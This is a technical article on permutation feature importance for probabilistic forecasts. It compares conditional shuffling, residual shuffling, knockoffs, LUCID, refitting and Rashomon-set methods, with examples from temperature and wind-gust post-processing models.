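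The factor also provides a warning sign that is easy to compute. An ideal forecast without X is at least as good as the climatological one, so X's conditional importance can't exceed twice the gap between the climatological score and the baseline. In the earlier example with air pressure at two towns, this ceiling is 0.467, but unrestricted shuffling gave importances of 1.636 and 1.395. When an unrestricted importance is above the ceiling, either the shuffle has created unrealistic combinations or the model is far from ideal.

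### Shuffling within subgroups

In practice, hardly any two cases have identical values for all the other inputs. The analyst has to decide which cases are similar enough to exchange values, or generate new values. Strobl and colleagues use the splits that a random forest has already made:

1. Score a tree on its out-of-bag cases.
2. Choose the inputs to hold fixed, for example those whose correlation with the input of interest is at least 0.2.
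3. Take every cutpoint that the tree uses on those inputs and extend it across the whole input space, which divides the space into cells.
4. Shuffle the input of interest only within each cell, and score the tree again.
5. Average the loss of accuracy over all trees.

Strobl and colleagues tested this on twelve inputs, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with one another. The conditional importances of two correlated inputs were almost equal to those of two independent inputs with coefficients of the same size, whereas the unrestricted importances had been far too high. They count this as an improvement, but full conditioning would make the correlated inputs much less important than the independent ones. Given the other three inputs in its group, a correlated input keeps only 13% of its variance, so in a linear model with the true coefficients its conditional importance would be 13% of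 that of a matching independent input. The cells were probably too coarse to hold the other inputs fixed, which puts the measure somewhere between unrestricted and conditional importance.

The choice of shuffle also changed an importance ranking on real data. For 310 short protein fragments described by 104 chemical properties, polarity at the third position rose from 11th to 7th under conditional shuffling. The properties it overtook included two that were correlated with influential inputs.

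Molnar, König and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic feature importance and effects with dependent features*, extend the idea to any model. For each input, they fit one extra tree that predicts it from the others, then shuffle the input within the tree's leaves. The input is nearly independent of the others inside a leaf, so the leaf's importance can be read as an ordinary permutation importance. However, *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) points out that the method works only if the data separate into such groups. Some correlation remains in large leaves, and small leaves contain too few cases to shuffle.

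### Shuffling residuals

Another approach shuffles only the part of an input that the other inputs cannot predict. The analyst regresses the input on the others, shuffles the residuals among cases and adds each shuffled residual to the fitted value of its new case. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* proposed this as conditional model reliance. The method can still produce impossible values. Borgonovo and colleagues give an example with two inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95, where shuffling the residuals produces some values below 0 or above 1.

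Their remedy converts the inputs to a normal scale first:

1. Replace each value of every input by the standard normal value at the same quantile. The median becomes 0, for example, and the 97.5% quantile becomes 1.96.
2. Regress the converted input of interest on the other converted inputs with a flexible method, and keep the residuals.
3. Shuffle the residuals across cases.
4. Add each shuffled residual to the fitted value for its new case.
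5. Convert the sum back to the original units through the quantiles, and score the model on the new cases.

The last conversion can only return values within the observed range of the input. If the inputs have a Gaussian copula, meaning that step 1 makes their joint distribution multivariate normal, the new cases follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input simulation with their own linear models, forests and neural networks, and scored them on new data. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowers the true conditional importance of the first two inputs from 0.167 to 0.033. The independent input with a coefficient of 0.5 has a higher importance, 0.042, so a correct conditional ranking differs from the order of the coefficients. With residual shuffling, the linear model and the network gave importances close to the true values, while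 the forest's varied more. With unrestricted shuffling, only the forest overstated the importance of the first two inputs. Hooker and Mentch's network had also overstated it, but Borgonovo and colleagues' network explained about 99% of the variance in new data, so it had probably learned the linear relationship well enough to extend it into the empty corners.

The largest errors occurred in a dataset of house values in 506 districts around Boston. One model was a linear regression that also included products of pairs of inputs, to which the theorem for linear models does not apply:

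| Input | Unrestricted shuffling | Shuffled residuals | Knockoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of land zoned for large plots | 220 | 0.72 | 54 |
| Crime rate | 95 | 0.65 | not stated |

The variance of the house values is about 84, so by the ceiling above no conditional importance under squared error should exceed 169. The first value is well above that. With shuffled residuals, the property-tax rate and access to highways became the most important inputs. A product of two inputs grows without limit as they move apart, whereas a random forest averages outcomes from its training data and cannot predict outside their range. This probably explains why extrapolation affected the forest far less in these data. The gap between 0.72 and 54 is also a reason for caution, because both methods are supposed to respect the correlations.

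### Knockoffs

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of an input that carries no information about the outcome beyond what the real inputs contain. Swapping any set of inputs with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all inputs and knockoffs unchanged, so a knockoff has the same correlations with the other inputs as the original does.

Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, use knockoffs to calculate what they call the conditional predictive impact. They train the model, generate the knockoffs, and score every test case once with the real input and once with its knockoff. The average difference is the importance, and a one-sided paired t-test checks whether it is above zero. The model does not need retraining, and the method can replace a group of inputs together.

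In 10,000 simulated datasets with correlated inputs, the knockoff test kept the false positive rate at the intended 5% for linear models, forests, neural networks and support vector machines. The refitting test was usually too cautious, but it produced too many false positives for a neural network trained on nonlinear data. The knockoff test also detected real effects more often than the refitting test did.

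No efficient method can generate the copies for every possible distribution, and Watson and Wright warn that poor knockoffs can invalidate the test. Generating the copies can also be slow. It took about 49 hours for 13,064 gene measurements from 94 breast cancer samples. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) proposes a version that needs only the conditional expectations of continuous inputs instead of their full distribution, and does not require separate training and test sets.

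### LUCID: drawing from an estimated distribution

Residual shuffling gives every case a residual from the same pool, which is wrong when the uncertainty about an input depends on the other inputs. Wang and colleagues illustrate the failure with an input X₁ that is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation |X₂|, where X₂ is standard normal. The best regression of X₁ on X₂ predicts 0 everywhere, so the residual method shuffles X₁ without restriction. A case with X₂ near zero should receive a replacement near zero, but it may receive a value of 2.

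LUCID replaces the regression with an estimate of the input's whole conditional distribution:

1. Divide the data into five parts. On four of them, estimate the distribution of the input given all the others. Wang and colleagues use a Bayesian method that sums many small regression trees.
2. For each case in the fifth part, draw many replacement values from the distribution estimated for that case.
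3. Run the fitted model with each replacement and average the squared change in its prediction.
4. Repeat until every part has served as the held-out fifth.

This gives an importance for each case, and the average over cases is the conditional importance. LUCID compares against the model's original prediction, not the outcome, so it measures how far the predictions move rather than how much accuracy they lose. For an ideal prediction under squared error, these two quantities are equal on average.

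Wang and colleagues compared several methods on simulated data for which they could calculate the right answer. These are the mean squared errors of the importance for individual cases, for four of the five datasets:

| Method | Independent inputs | Correlated inputs | Spread depends on another input | Interacting inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.449 | 0.401 |
| Adversarial random forests | 0.144 | 0.005 | 0.454 | 1.298 |
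| Subgroups | 0.008 | 0.015 | 1.173 | 83.329 |
| Shuffled residuals, normal scale | 0.543 | 0.011 | 2.485 | 4.315 |
| Unrestricted shuffling | 0.008 | 4.431 | 2.065 | 83.135 |

Unrestricted shuffling was more accurate than LUCID when the inputs were independent, because there was no dependence to estimate. All the conditional methods handled correlation alone well. Their results differ in the last two columns, and with interacting inputs the subgroup method was no better than unrestricted shuffling. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) applies adversarial random forests to this problem, modeling the joint distribution of all the inputs. When Wang and colleagues added up to 20 inputs of pure noise, the forests' error rose sharply, while LUCID's was much more stable.

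In the example where the spread of X₁ depends on X₂, the residual method gives the correct overall importance under squared error because its errors for individual cases cancel in the average. They do not cancel under the CRPS. If the forecast is N(X₁, 1) and Y = X₁ + noise, the true conditional importance is 0.400, but shuffling residuals gives 0.428. This 7% error is small, but testing the method only on point forecasts would miss it.

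The conditional distribution of an input is a distributional forecast with that input as the outcome, so an analyst can fit it with the same software as the main model. The analyst can also check its calibration before relying on replacement values drawn from it.

### Refitting without the input

Refitting avoids extrapolation because both models forecast only real cases. But the new model can recover information that the removed input shared with the remaining inputs, so the result describes the data and the training procedure, and reveals little about how the original model used the input. Hooker and Mentch also tried shuffling the input in the training data and retraining, which keeps the number of inputs the same. In their simulation, this method, dropping the input, and conditional shuffling all gave the same ranking and placed the correlated pair lower. In hourly bicycle rental data,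 a forest's ordinary out-of-bag measure rated temperature as important, but shuffling temperature and retraining showed that it hardly mattered.

Retraining without each input takes at least one training run per input. For a weather network with 40 inputs whose forecasts average ten training runs, that means 400 extra runs, and the differences between runs can easily hide a small importance. Bénard and colleagues describe a shortcut for forests that requires only the original forest. When a tree splits on the removed input, they send each case down both branches, then forecast from the training cases that reach the same set of leaves.

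Bénard and colleagues tested refitting for forecasts of full distributions with correlated inputs. The ten inputs were normally distributed, with pairwise correlations of 0.5 except for 0.9 between X₁ and X₁₀. The mean of the outcome depended on X₁ and X₂, and its spread depended on X₃, X₄ and X₅. With 3,000 cases, their measure ranked these five inputs highest. Ordinary permutation importance, computed for a forest that predicted only the mean, ranked the irrelevant X₁₀ second and was negative for the three spread inputs. Bénard and colleagues also repeatedly removed the least important input from nine real datasets. Choosing that input by refitting gave a better total score in eight of the nine than choosing it by how often the forest splits on each input, though in some cases the difference was very small.

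### What has been tested on distributional forecasts

| Method | Extra work | Main weakness | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroups | The forest's own splits, or one tree per input | Coarse groups leave correlation in place | Point forecasts, class labels |
| Shuffled residuals | One regression per input | Wrong when the spread of the residuals varies | Point forecasts |
| Knockoffs | Synthetic copies of the inputs | Poor copies invalidate the test | Point forecasts, probabilities of a class |
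| LUCID | One conditional distribution per input | Heavy computation | Point forecasts |
| Refitting | One new forecasting model per input | Variation between training runs | Full distributions, point forecasts |

Among the forecasts used with the shuffling methods, Watson and Wright's class probabilities are the closest to a distributional forecast, because their loss, cross-entropy, is the log score for an outcome with a few possible values. The way a method replaces values does not depend on the score, so an analyst can pass the new inputs to a distributional model and compute the CRPS without changing anything else. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (2024) notes that tests based on prediction usually detect only the part of the outcome's distribution that the loss function covers, typically the mean. A strictly proper score makes the result more informative,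 because a conditional importance of zero then means, for an ideal forecast, that the input adds nothing to any part of the distribution.

### Is unrestricted shuffling wrong?

Critics think analysts should stop using unrestricted shuffling when inputs are correlated. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), the journal version of Hooker and Mentch's study, concludes that a reliable measure requires at least one more model, hence its subtitle, "there is no free variable importance". Borgonovo and colleagues call methods based on unrestricted permutations flawed.

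Defenders of permutation importance reply that it describes what the fitted model relies on. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) accepts that shuffling inputs independently causes extrapolation, but adds that it gives insight into the model's mechanism, while conditional measures mix the effects of dependent inputs. For example, two nearly identical inputs can both have a conditional importance near zero even if the model depends heavily on them. A letter on random forests, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, calls the high importance of an input that is merely correlated with an influential one "not outright wrong", because there is more than one concept of importance. In genetics, *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* suggests that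 high values for a group of correlated markers may help researchers locate the variant responsible.

The dispute has not led to an agreed practice. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent versions of TreeSHAP, a popular tool that divides a tree model's prediction among its inputs, use unrestricted replacement by default.

The defence is convincing for the linear models in Hooker and Mentch's theorem, where the importance depends only on the fitted coefficient and the variance of the input. It is weaker for forests and networks. Their forecasts for impossible cases are also part of the fitted model, but nobody will ever use them, and two models that agree on every real case can differ on impossible ones. An unrestricted importance for such a model therefore reflects both its reliance on the input and the arbitrary way it extrapolates.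 Comparing this importance with a conditional importance, or with the ceiling, gives some idea of how much extrapolation contributes.

Impossible cases sometimes reach a working model. If one data feed fails and delivers values from the wrong day while the others remain correct, the forecasts get worse in much the same way as they do after an unrestricted shuffle. A weather service should therefore use unrestricted shuffling to estimate the damage such a fault would cause. If it is deciding whether to stop paying for the feed, it should refit the model without that feed.

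## Why models with the same inputs rank them differently

Permutation importance describes one fitted model, so an input can have very different importances in two models that use the same inputs and forecast equally well. The models may divide shared information differently among correlated inputs. Rankings may also differ because one model forecasts the wrong spread or has learned less from the data. Some published differences arise because analysts measured importance in different ways.

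### Identical forecasts, different importances

Let X₁ be standard normal, let X₂ be an exact copy of X₁, and let Y = X₁ + noise, where the noise is also standard normal. Three models issue a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 1 and differ only in their formula for the mean. Their CRPS importances are:

| Forecast mean | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.467 | 0 | 0.467 |
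| (X₁ + X₂)/2 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.467 |
| 3X₁ − 2X₂ | 2.44 | 1.39 | 0.467 |

Because X₂ always equals X₁, all three formulas give the same mean in every real case, so the forecasts are identical and no test set could show that one model is better than another. Yet X₂ has no importance in the first model and the same importance as X₁ in the second. In the third, X₂ is about three times as important as X₁ is in the first.

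The numbers depend only on the weight a that the formula gives to the shuffled input. Shuffling the input moves the centre of the forecast by a times the gap between two independent standard normal values, which gives

CRPS importance = 2(√(1 + a²) − 1)/√π

Under the log score the importance is a², so the sign of a makes no difference. In the third model, X₂ moves the forecast in the wrong direction and X₁ moves it too far in the right direction to make up for this, so both have large importances, 9 for X₁ and 4 for X₂. Shuffling the two inputs together removes the ambiguity because only the sum of their weights then matters, and that sum is 1 in all three models.

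The data can't determine the weights, so the training method does. A penalty on squared weights, which is common in regressions and networks, favours the equal split, because 0.5² + 0.5² is the smallest sum of squares for two weights that add up to 1. A penalty on absolute weights rules out the third model but is the same for the first two. In a random forest, the two copies are equally good candidates for every split, so they share the importance about equally on average.

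Exact copies are rare, but near copies are common among weather variables. If the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is 0.99, the mean CRPS is 0.25% worse for the second model than for the first, and 4% worse for the third. At a correlation of 0.9, the gaps are 2.5% and 37%. The data therefore rule out extreme weights as the correlation falls, but an equal split still worsens the mean CRPS only slightly.

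### Errors of spread and of fit

A model's stated spread also affects its importances. Take Y = X + noise again, and let each model centre its forecast correctly on X but state a standard deviation of h, when the true value is 1:

| Stated standard deviation | Mean CRPS | CRPS importance of X | Relative importance | Log-score importance of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 0.546 | 90% | 4 |
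| 1 (correct) | 0.564 | 0.467 | 83% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.327 | 50% | 0.25 |

All three models use X in exactly the same way. The narrow forecasts only make the errors after shuffling more expensive. The log-score importance is 1/h², which has no upper limit. The CRPS importance is

√(2/π) × (√(3 + h²) − √(1 + h²))

and never exceeds 0.584, the value for a model that forecasts a single number. An analyst who compares a calibrated model with an overconfident one should therefore expect the overconfident one to have higher importances for inputs that move the centre, especially under the log score.

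A wrong spread can also change the relative importance of inputs within one model. In the earlier two-input example, X₁ sets the centre and X₂ sets the standard deviation at 1 or 2. If a model halves every standard deviation, both log-score importances rise by a factor of four, so their ratio stays the same. Under the CRPS, the importance of X₁ rises from 0.367 to 0.437, while that of X₂ falls from 0.046 to 0.024. Shuffling X₂ gives some narrow cases a wider forecast, which corrects the overconfidence and partly offsets the worse scores in other cases.

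Modest differences in skill can also lead to large differences in importance. Suppose a model has learned only half of the effect of X and forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0.5X and variance 1.25. That variance matches the model's errors, so the histogram of F(y) is flat and the model passes the usual calibration check. Its mean CRPS is 0.631, 12% worse than the ideal forecast's, but the importance of X is 0.231, half its value for the ideal forecast.

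### Three temperature networks

Rasp and Lerch compared input importance across three of their networks for German temperatures. All three received the ensemble forecasts of many weather variables and station details. The first is linear. The second adds a station embedding, two numbers per station that the network learns during training. The third also has a hidden layer, which allows nonlinear effects.

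| Network | Mean CRPS in 2016, after training on 2007–2015 | Importances |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.91 °C | Station altitude and grid-cell altitude rank next after the mean temperature forecast |
| Linear with station embedding | 0.87 °C | Station altitude matters less |
| Hidden layer and station embedding | 0.78 °C | Higher overall and more evenly distributed |

Altitude's high rank in the first network makes sense, because interpolating from the weather simulation's grid to the station does not correct for height. Apart from temperature and the two altitudes, only shortwave radiation and the humidity at 850 hPa mattered much. Rasp and Lerch suspect that the networks use this humidity as a substitute for cloud cover, although the ensemble's cloud cover forecast is also an input.

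The embedding reduced the importance of station altitude because it can carry the same information. In the linear network, altitude and the embedding each add a fixed amount to a station's forecast. As in the copied-input example, if the weight on altitude changes, different embedding values can cancel the change at every station. The data therefore can't determine how much of the height correction comes from altitude, so the split depends on the starting weights and on how training proceeds.

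The hidden layer raised the importance of altitude again, along with that of the heat fluxes and total cloud cover. Some increase is expected because this network's mean CRPS is 14% lower than the first network's. But altitude could also have gained importance that the embedding lost. Shuffling the embedding, altitudes, latitude and longitude together would show how much each network depends on station information overall.

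Rasp and Lerch also fitted a boosted regression and a quantile regression forest separately at each station, where altitude is constant and therefore useless as an input. Without any station details, these models had a mean CRPS of 0.80 and 0.81 °C respectively, within 4% of the best network's score. Altitude has no importance in either model, though it ranks near the top in some of the networks.

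### Wind gusts: three networks and a forest

Input importances differed little among Schulz and Lerch's three wind-gust networks, which were tested at 175 German stations. The gust ensemble ranked first, followed by the spatial inputs, mainly the station embedding, the altitude and the ensemble's average bias at the station. The day of the year, shortwave radiation and several temperatures also contributed.

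This agreement is less surprising given how much the networks had in common. Each had two hidden layers and a ten-number station embedding, and Schulz and Lerch averaged ten training runs of each. The networks were also nearly equal in skill and calibration. Intervals meant to contain 90.5% of the outcomes contained 91.5%, 90.4% and 90.2%. For these networks, the form of the forecast (a named distribution, quantiles or bins) hardly affected the importances, but a different kind of model might rank the inputs differently.

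The study's quantile regression forest did rank the inputs differently. Its ten most important inputs all described wind speed. Schulz and Lerch attribute this to the random choice of inputs at each split, which lets correlated wind variables replace one another and spreads the importance among them.

However, the two rankings are not directly comparable, because the measures differ in almost every respect:

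| | Networks | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Score | CRPS | A metric tied to the rule that builds the trees |
| Data | Test year 2016 | Out-of-bag cases from the training years |
| Models | One per lead time, for all stations | One per station and lead time |
| Gust ensemble | Shuffled as a group | Inputs shuffled one at a time |
| Reported value | Relative importance | Median over the stations |

A forest fitted to one station can't use altitude or the station's average bias, so its ranking omits the second most important group in the networks. Taking the median importance over stations hides an input that matters greatly at only a few coastal or mountain stations. Shuffling one wind variable at a time leaves the others in place, which lowers the importance of each.

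The rankings overlap. The day of the year and shortwave radiation also had some importance in the forest, especially at the longer lead times, which cover the evening. The study measured importance in its gradient-boosting models a third way, by the size of their coefficients. For the location parameter, wind variables and the day of the year also ranked just behind the gust forecast in these models.

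A direct comparison would score the forest with the CRPS on 2016 data, shuffle each input only among days at the same station, and shuffle all the wind variables together as one group for both kinds of model. That group would probably rank first in both.

Even networks that forecast equally well can distribute importance differently, as Höhlein and colleagues found for their two network families.

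### The range over all good models

One response to this variety is to report how far an input's importance can vary among good models. Breiman gave the problem a name, the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici turned it into a measure called model class reliance, in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. It works in four steps:

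1. Choose a class of models, which may include several types.
2. Choose a reference model and a tolerance ε.
3. Keep every model in the class whose expected score is at most ε worse than the reference model's. This is the Rashomon set.
4. Find the lowest and the highest importance of the input in that set.

If even the highest importance is low, no good model in the class depends much on the input, and the analyst can drop it with little loss in forecast quality. Every good model relies heavily on the input when even the lowest importance is high. A wide range means that the importance depends on which good model the analyst fit. The range covers every model in the class that is good enough, so it does not depend on the training algorithm.

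The copied-input example becomes a full calculation if X₂ is a near copy and the outcome is still X₁ + noise. Let the class contain all normal forecasts with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of a₁X₁ + a₂X₂, with any weights, and let the tolerance be 1% of the best possible CRPS. The ranges of the CRPS importance are:

| Correlation between X₁ and X₂ | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
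| 0 | 0.41 to 0.52 | 0 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 to 0.72 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 0 to 1.39 | 0 to 0.46 | 0.41 to 0.52 |

At a correlation of 0.99, a good model can ignore X₁ or depend on it three times as much as the ideal forecast does. The range of importance for the pair, however, is the same at every correlation. Any good model must use the information the two inputs carry, and shuffling them together removes that information whichever input the model relies on.

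Fisher, Rudin and Dominici applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The formula is secret, so they could not shuffle its inputs and instead measured how much any model in a flexible class could depend on race and sex while still predicting COMPAS scores relatively well. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This assumes that at least one of these models depends on those inputs as much as COMPAS does.

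The full range of importance is hard to compute for the models that most forecasters use. The calculation is easy for linear models under squared error and harder for kernel models, and Fisher and colleagues call it an open problem for neural networks. If a forecaster trains twenty good networks, the full range includes their highest and lowest importance but may extend further in both directions. Twenty training runs of one design therefore tend to understate how much the importance could vary.

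Fisher and colleagues' theoretical guarantees also assume that the loss is bounded. The CRPS is bounded if outcomes and forecasts stay within a known range. The log score is not, because the forecast density at the outcome can be arbitrarily close to zero. Even for bounded losses, the guaranteed intervals are too wide for practical use, so they use a bootstrap in their applications.

Later work reports more than the two ends of the range. According to *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025), analysts can plot an input's importance in every near-optimal model as a cloud of points or estimate its distribution. Most examples use small models because computers can list many of them. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) found that in a set of good sparse regressions, inputs 599 and 600 could replace each other and had similar importances, as near copies would.

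*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared input rankings from the single best tree with rankings from at least 10,000 near-optimal trees. Its measure removes an input and records how much worse the whole set of trees becomes. The rank correlation, Kendall's τ, is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Results for three of the datasets were:

| Dataset | Best tree against 10,000 trees | Best 100 trees against 10,000 trees |
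|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| anneal | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| bank | −0.22 | 0.64 |

A hundred good trees agreed with the full set much better than the best single tree did.

A tolerance that is too generous admits poor models. In one task in *CASHomon Sets* (2026), which collects near-optimal models from several model classes, some decision trees in a competing set had negative permutation importances, and the set included trees with a worse Brier score than a constant forecast. An analyst can screen out such models by comparing each one with the climatological forecast before looking at importances.

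### Combining the models first

Breiman suggested averaging many good models and interpreting the result. Fisher and colleagues reply that the same problem may arise with the averages, since many different ones may also fit the data well.

The three models with copied inputs illustrate both sides. Averaging their means gives 1.5X₁ − 0.5X₂. The forecasts are the same as before, but the importances are not:

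| | X₁ alone | X₂ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three models' importances | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| Importance in the combined model | 0.91 | 0.13 |

Combining the models lowered each input's importance below its average across the separate models. In this example, combining can never raise importance above that average, because an input's importance is a convex function of its weight. X₂'s importance fell more because its weights of 0, 0.5 and −2 partly cancel. The combined importances of 0.91 and 0.13 are still arbitrary, since adding a fourth model with a different pair of weights would change them.

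*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring input importance in a combined model instead of averaging the importances from its members. The aim is to estimate how important an input would be in the best possible model. The error in this estimate comes partly from the finite test set and partly from the fitted model predicting less well than the best possible one. Averaging importances reduces only the first part, while averaging the models' predictions reduces both.

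The gain is largest for refit importance, which compares two separately trained models, each with its own shortfall. Under squared error, if B models have predictions with correlation ρ, then apart from error due to the test set

error with combined models = error with averaged importances × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/B)

Combining ten models with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the error to 55% of its former size. Combining helps more when the models differ more.

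Permutation importance compares the same model's scores before and after the shuffle, so most of the model's shortfall cancels in the subtraction. Paillard and colleagues tested this with forests and neural networks on three simulated problems with 20 inputs and 512 cases, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The combined models predicted much better than the individual models in them, but their permutation importances were barely more accurate.

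These results cover predictions of means and classes, not full distributions. The theory for permutation importance also requires that every combination of input values can occur, and the inputs in the simulations were independent or had correlations of only 0.3. When inputs are strongly correlated, shuffling creates impossible cases, and separately trained networks disagree most about those, so combining may matter more than in the experiments.

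The recommendation also does not specify how to combine distributional forecasts. Like Rasp and Lerch, Schulz and Lerch average the distribution parameters for their parametric network, but they average quantiles for the other two. They avoid averaging bin probabilities because this tends to make forecasts too wide. Location inputs have lower importances when forecasts are too wide, as the spread table shows. Two analysts who combine the same ten networks differently could therefore report different importances.

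Combining networks also hides the variation between runs. Höhlein and colleagues avoided this by measuring importance separately in each of 20 networks. For skill, they drew ten of the 20 networks at random, combined them, and repeated this 50 times. The same scheme would work for importance, but the draws overlap. If the importance of a combined forecast behaves roughly like an average over its members, the variance between draws is only half the variance between independent sets of ten networks, which makes the standard deviation about 30% too small.

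### Comparing two models fairly

A comparison of two or more models can avoid most of these problems if the analyst takes the following steps:

1. Train all the models on the same cases with the same inputs, and keep the same later period for testing.
2. Compare the mean scores and the calibration before looking at any importances.
3. Put inputs that carry the same information into one group, and use the same groups for every model.
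4. Draw the permutations once and use them for all the models, with the same restrictions on which cases may exchange values.
5. Score every model with the same rule.
6. Divide each importance by that model's own baseline score, and report the undivided values as well.
7. Repeat the training and measure the importances for every repetition.
8. Calculate how well the rankings agree, with an interval.

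If the calibration check in step 2 finds a wrong spread, the analyst can multiply all the standard deviations by a factor estimated on validation data and then measure importance. A gap in skill can't be corrected this way. The models are still worth comparing, but part of any difference in importance then reflects what the weaker model failed to learn. There is no standard threshold for an acceptable gap, and the example above, where a model only half-learned the effect of X, shows that even a 12% gap can be too large.

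Inputs that carry overlapping information should be in the same group, whatever their column names. A station embedding belongs with altitude, latitude and longitude, and an ensemble's mean belongs with its individual members if one of the models receives them. Measures designed for correlated inputs are an alternative, but they require an extra model whose errors can differ from input to input.

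Using the same permutations for every model removes a source of noise without extra computation. With 1,000 test cases, the importance of 0.467 had a standard deviation of 0.019 from the random shuffle alone. For two models with identical forecasts, the difference in joint importance would therefore have a standard deviation of 0.027 if the analyst shuffled separately for each, but would be exactly zero if both used the same permutations.

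Step 6 includes both absolute and relative importance because relative importance also rises when the baseline improves. If shuffling an input raises the mean CRPS by 0.10 °C, its relative importance is 11% in a network with a baseline mean CRPS of 0.91 °C and 13% in one with 0.78 °C.

For step 8, Spearman's rank correlation is the usual choice. If p inputs have ranks that differ by d between two models, then

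r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (p(p² − 1))

when there are no ties. A correlation over all inputs can be misleadingly low. Suppose that 5 of 40 inputs matter and both models rank those five identically, while the other 35 are pure noise and fall into random order. The expected correlation is only 0.33, although the models agree on everything that matters. The decision trees in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* probably provide a real example. On the dataset called anneal, the rankings from the best tree and from 10,000 trees had a correlation of only 0.02, but their lists of the five most important inputs overlapped by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Calculating the correlation only over groups with an importance clearly above zero in at least one model avoids the problem, and so does comparing the top five directly.

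To get an interval, the analyst can draw blocks of test days with replacement, pick training repetitions at random, and recompute the importances, the rankings and their correlation each time. Both models must use the same days in each round.

Retraining the same network changes its importance ranking somewhat, so the rank correlation between two different models is best judged against the correlation between independent sets of training runs of one model. If two such sets for a network have a rank correlation of 0.85, a correlation of 0.83 between that network and a forest gives no reason to think that the two models rank the inputs differently. A correlation of 0.4 would indicate a real difference. Repeating the comparison with inputs permuted in larger groups would then show whether the models use different information or only divide their reliance on the same information differently among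 the inputs.

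## Why a high rank does not make an input a cause

Permutation importance can't show that the top-ranked input is the main driver of the outcome, though readers often take it that way. The analyst shuffles the input and leaves every outcome in place, so the result shows how the forecasts respond to a changed input, not how the weather, the price or the patient would respond.

*Null importance* (2026) distinguishes several ways an input can be irrelevant. It may be unrelated to the outcome on its own, unrelated to it given the other inputs, useless for reducing the error, ignored by the model, or without any effect on the outcome. Under certain premises, importance values can provide evidence about the first four, but only the last concerns causes.

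### What each kind of importance allows one to infer

Most of the premises in this table come from *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) proves the conclusion in the top row. The table concerns expected importances, so estimates also have sampling error.

| Result | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
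| Ordinary shuffling, not zero | None | The model relies on the input, and the input is related to the outcome or to other inputs |
| Ordinary shuffling, not zero | Among cases with the same outcome, the input is independent of the other inputs | The input is related to the outcome |
| Ordinary shuffling, zero | Ideal forecast, log score, and an input independent of the others both overall and among cases with the same outcome | The input is unrelated to the outcome |
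| Conditional shuffling, not zero | Replacement values follow the true conditional distribution | The model relies on the input, and the input is related to the outcome given the other inputs |
| Conditional shuffling, zero | The same, plus an ideal forecast and the log score | The input adds nothing to the others |
| Refitting, not zero | Both models are the best possible for the score | The input is related to the outcome given the other inputs |
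| Refitting, zero | The same, with the log score | The input adds nothing to the others |

A positive importance under ordinary shuffling doesn't even prove that the input is related to the outcome. Let the outcome Y be standard normal noise, let X₁ be an input independent of Y, and let X₂ be an exact copy of X₁. A model forecasts a normal distribution with mean X₁ − X₂ and variance 1. This is the ideal forecast because X₁ − X₂ is always zero. After X₁ is shuffled, the two inputs no longer cancel, and the mean CRPS rises by 0.467, the same importance X had in the earlier example where Y = X + noise.

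Ordinary fitting can produce such models. The guide simulates 10,000 cases with five inputs, two of which, x₁ and x₂, are near copies of each other and independent of the outcome. A linear regression with products of inputs explained 99.7% of the variance in test data. It also contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, so both irrelevant inputs had positive importance.

The problem remains even when the inputs are independent. If two fair coins are tossed and the outcome is 1 when they land differently and 0 when they match, a perfect model has a Brier score of 0. Shuffling one coin's values makes half of the model's forecasts wrong and raises the score to 0.5. Yet a forecast based on that coin alone can't do better than chance. The coins are independent overall, but among cases with the same outcome, each determines the other, which is why the premise in the table refers to such cases.

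Under conditional shuffling, an input that adds no information beyond the other inputs has an expected importance of zero even if the model is bad. Refitting requires an assumption about model quality, whereas conditional shuffling does not, because one of the two models trained for refitting may be worse for reasons unrelated to the input.

The guide proves the conclusions about zeros for cross-entropy, which is the log score for categories. The proof also works for the CRPS and any other strictly proper score, because it needs only a divergence that is positive whenever the forecast differs from the truth. It does not work for squared error, which ignores the forecast's spread.

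In practice, an input may have zero importance for many reasons, for example because the model did not learn the relationship, the input hardly varied in the test period, or another input carries the same information. König and colleagues point out that a zero is not evidence that there is no relationship.

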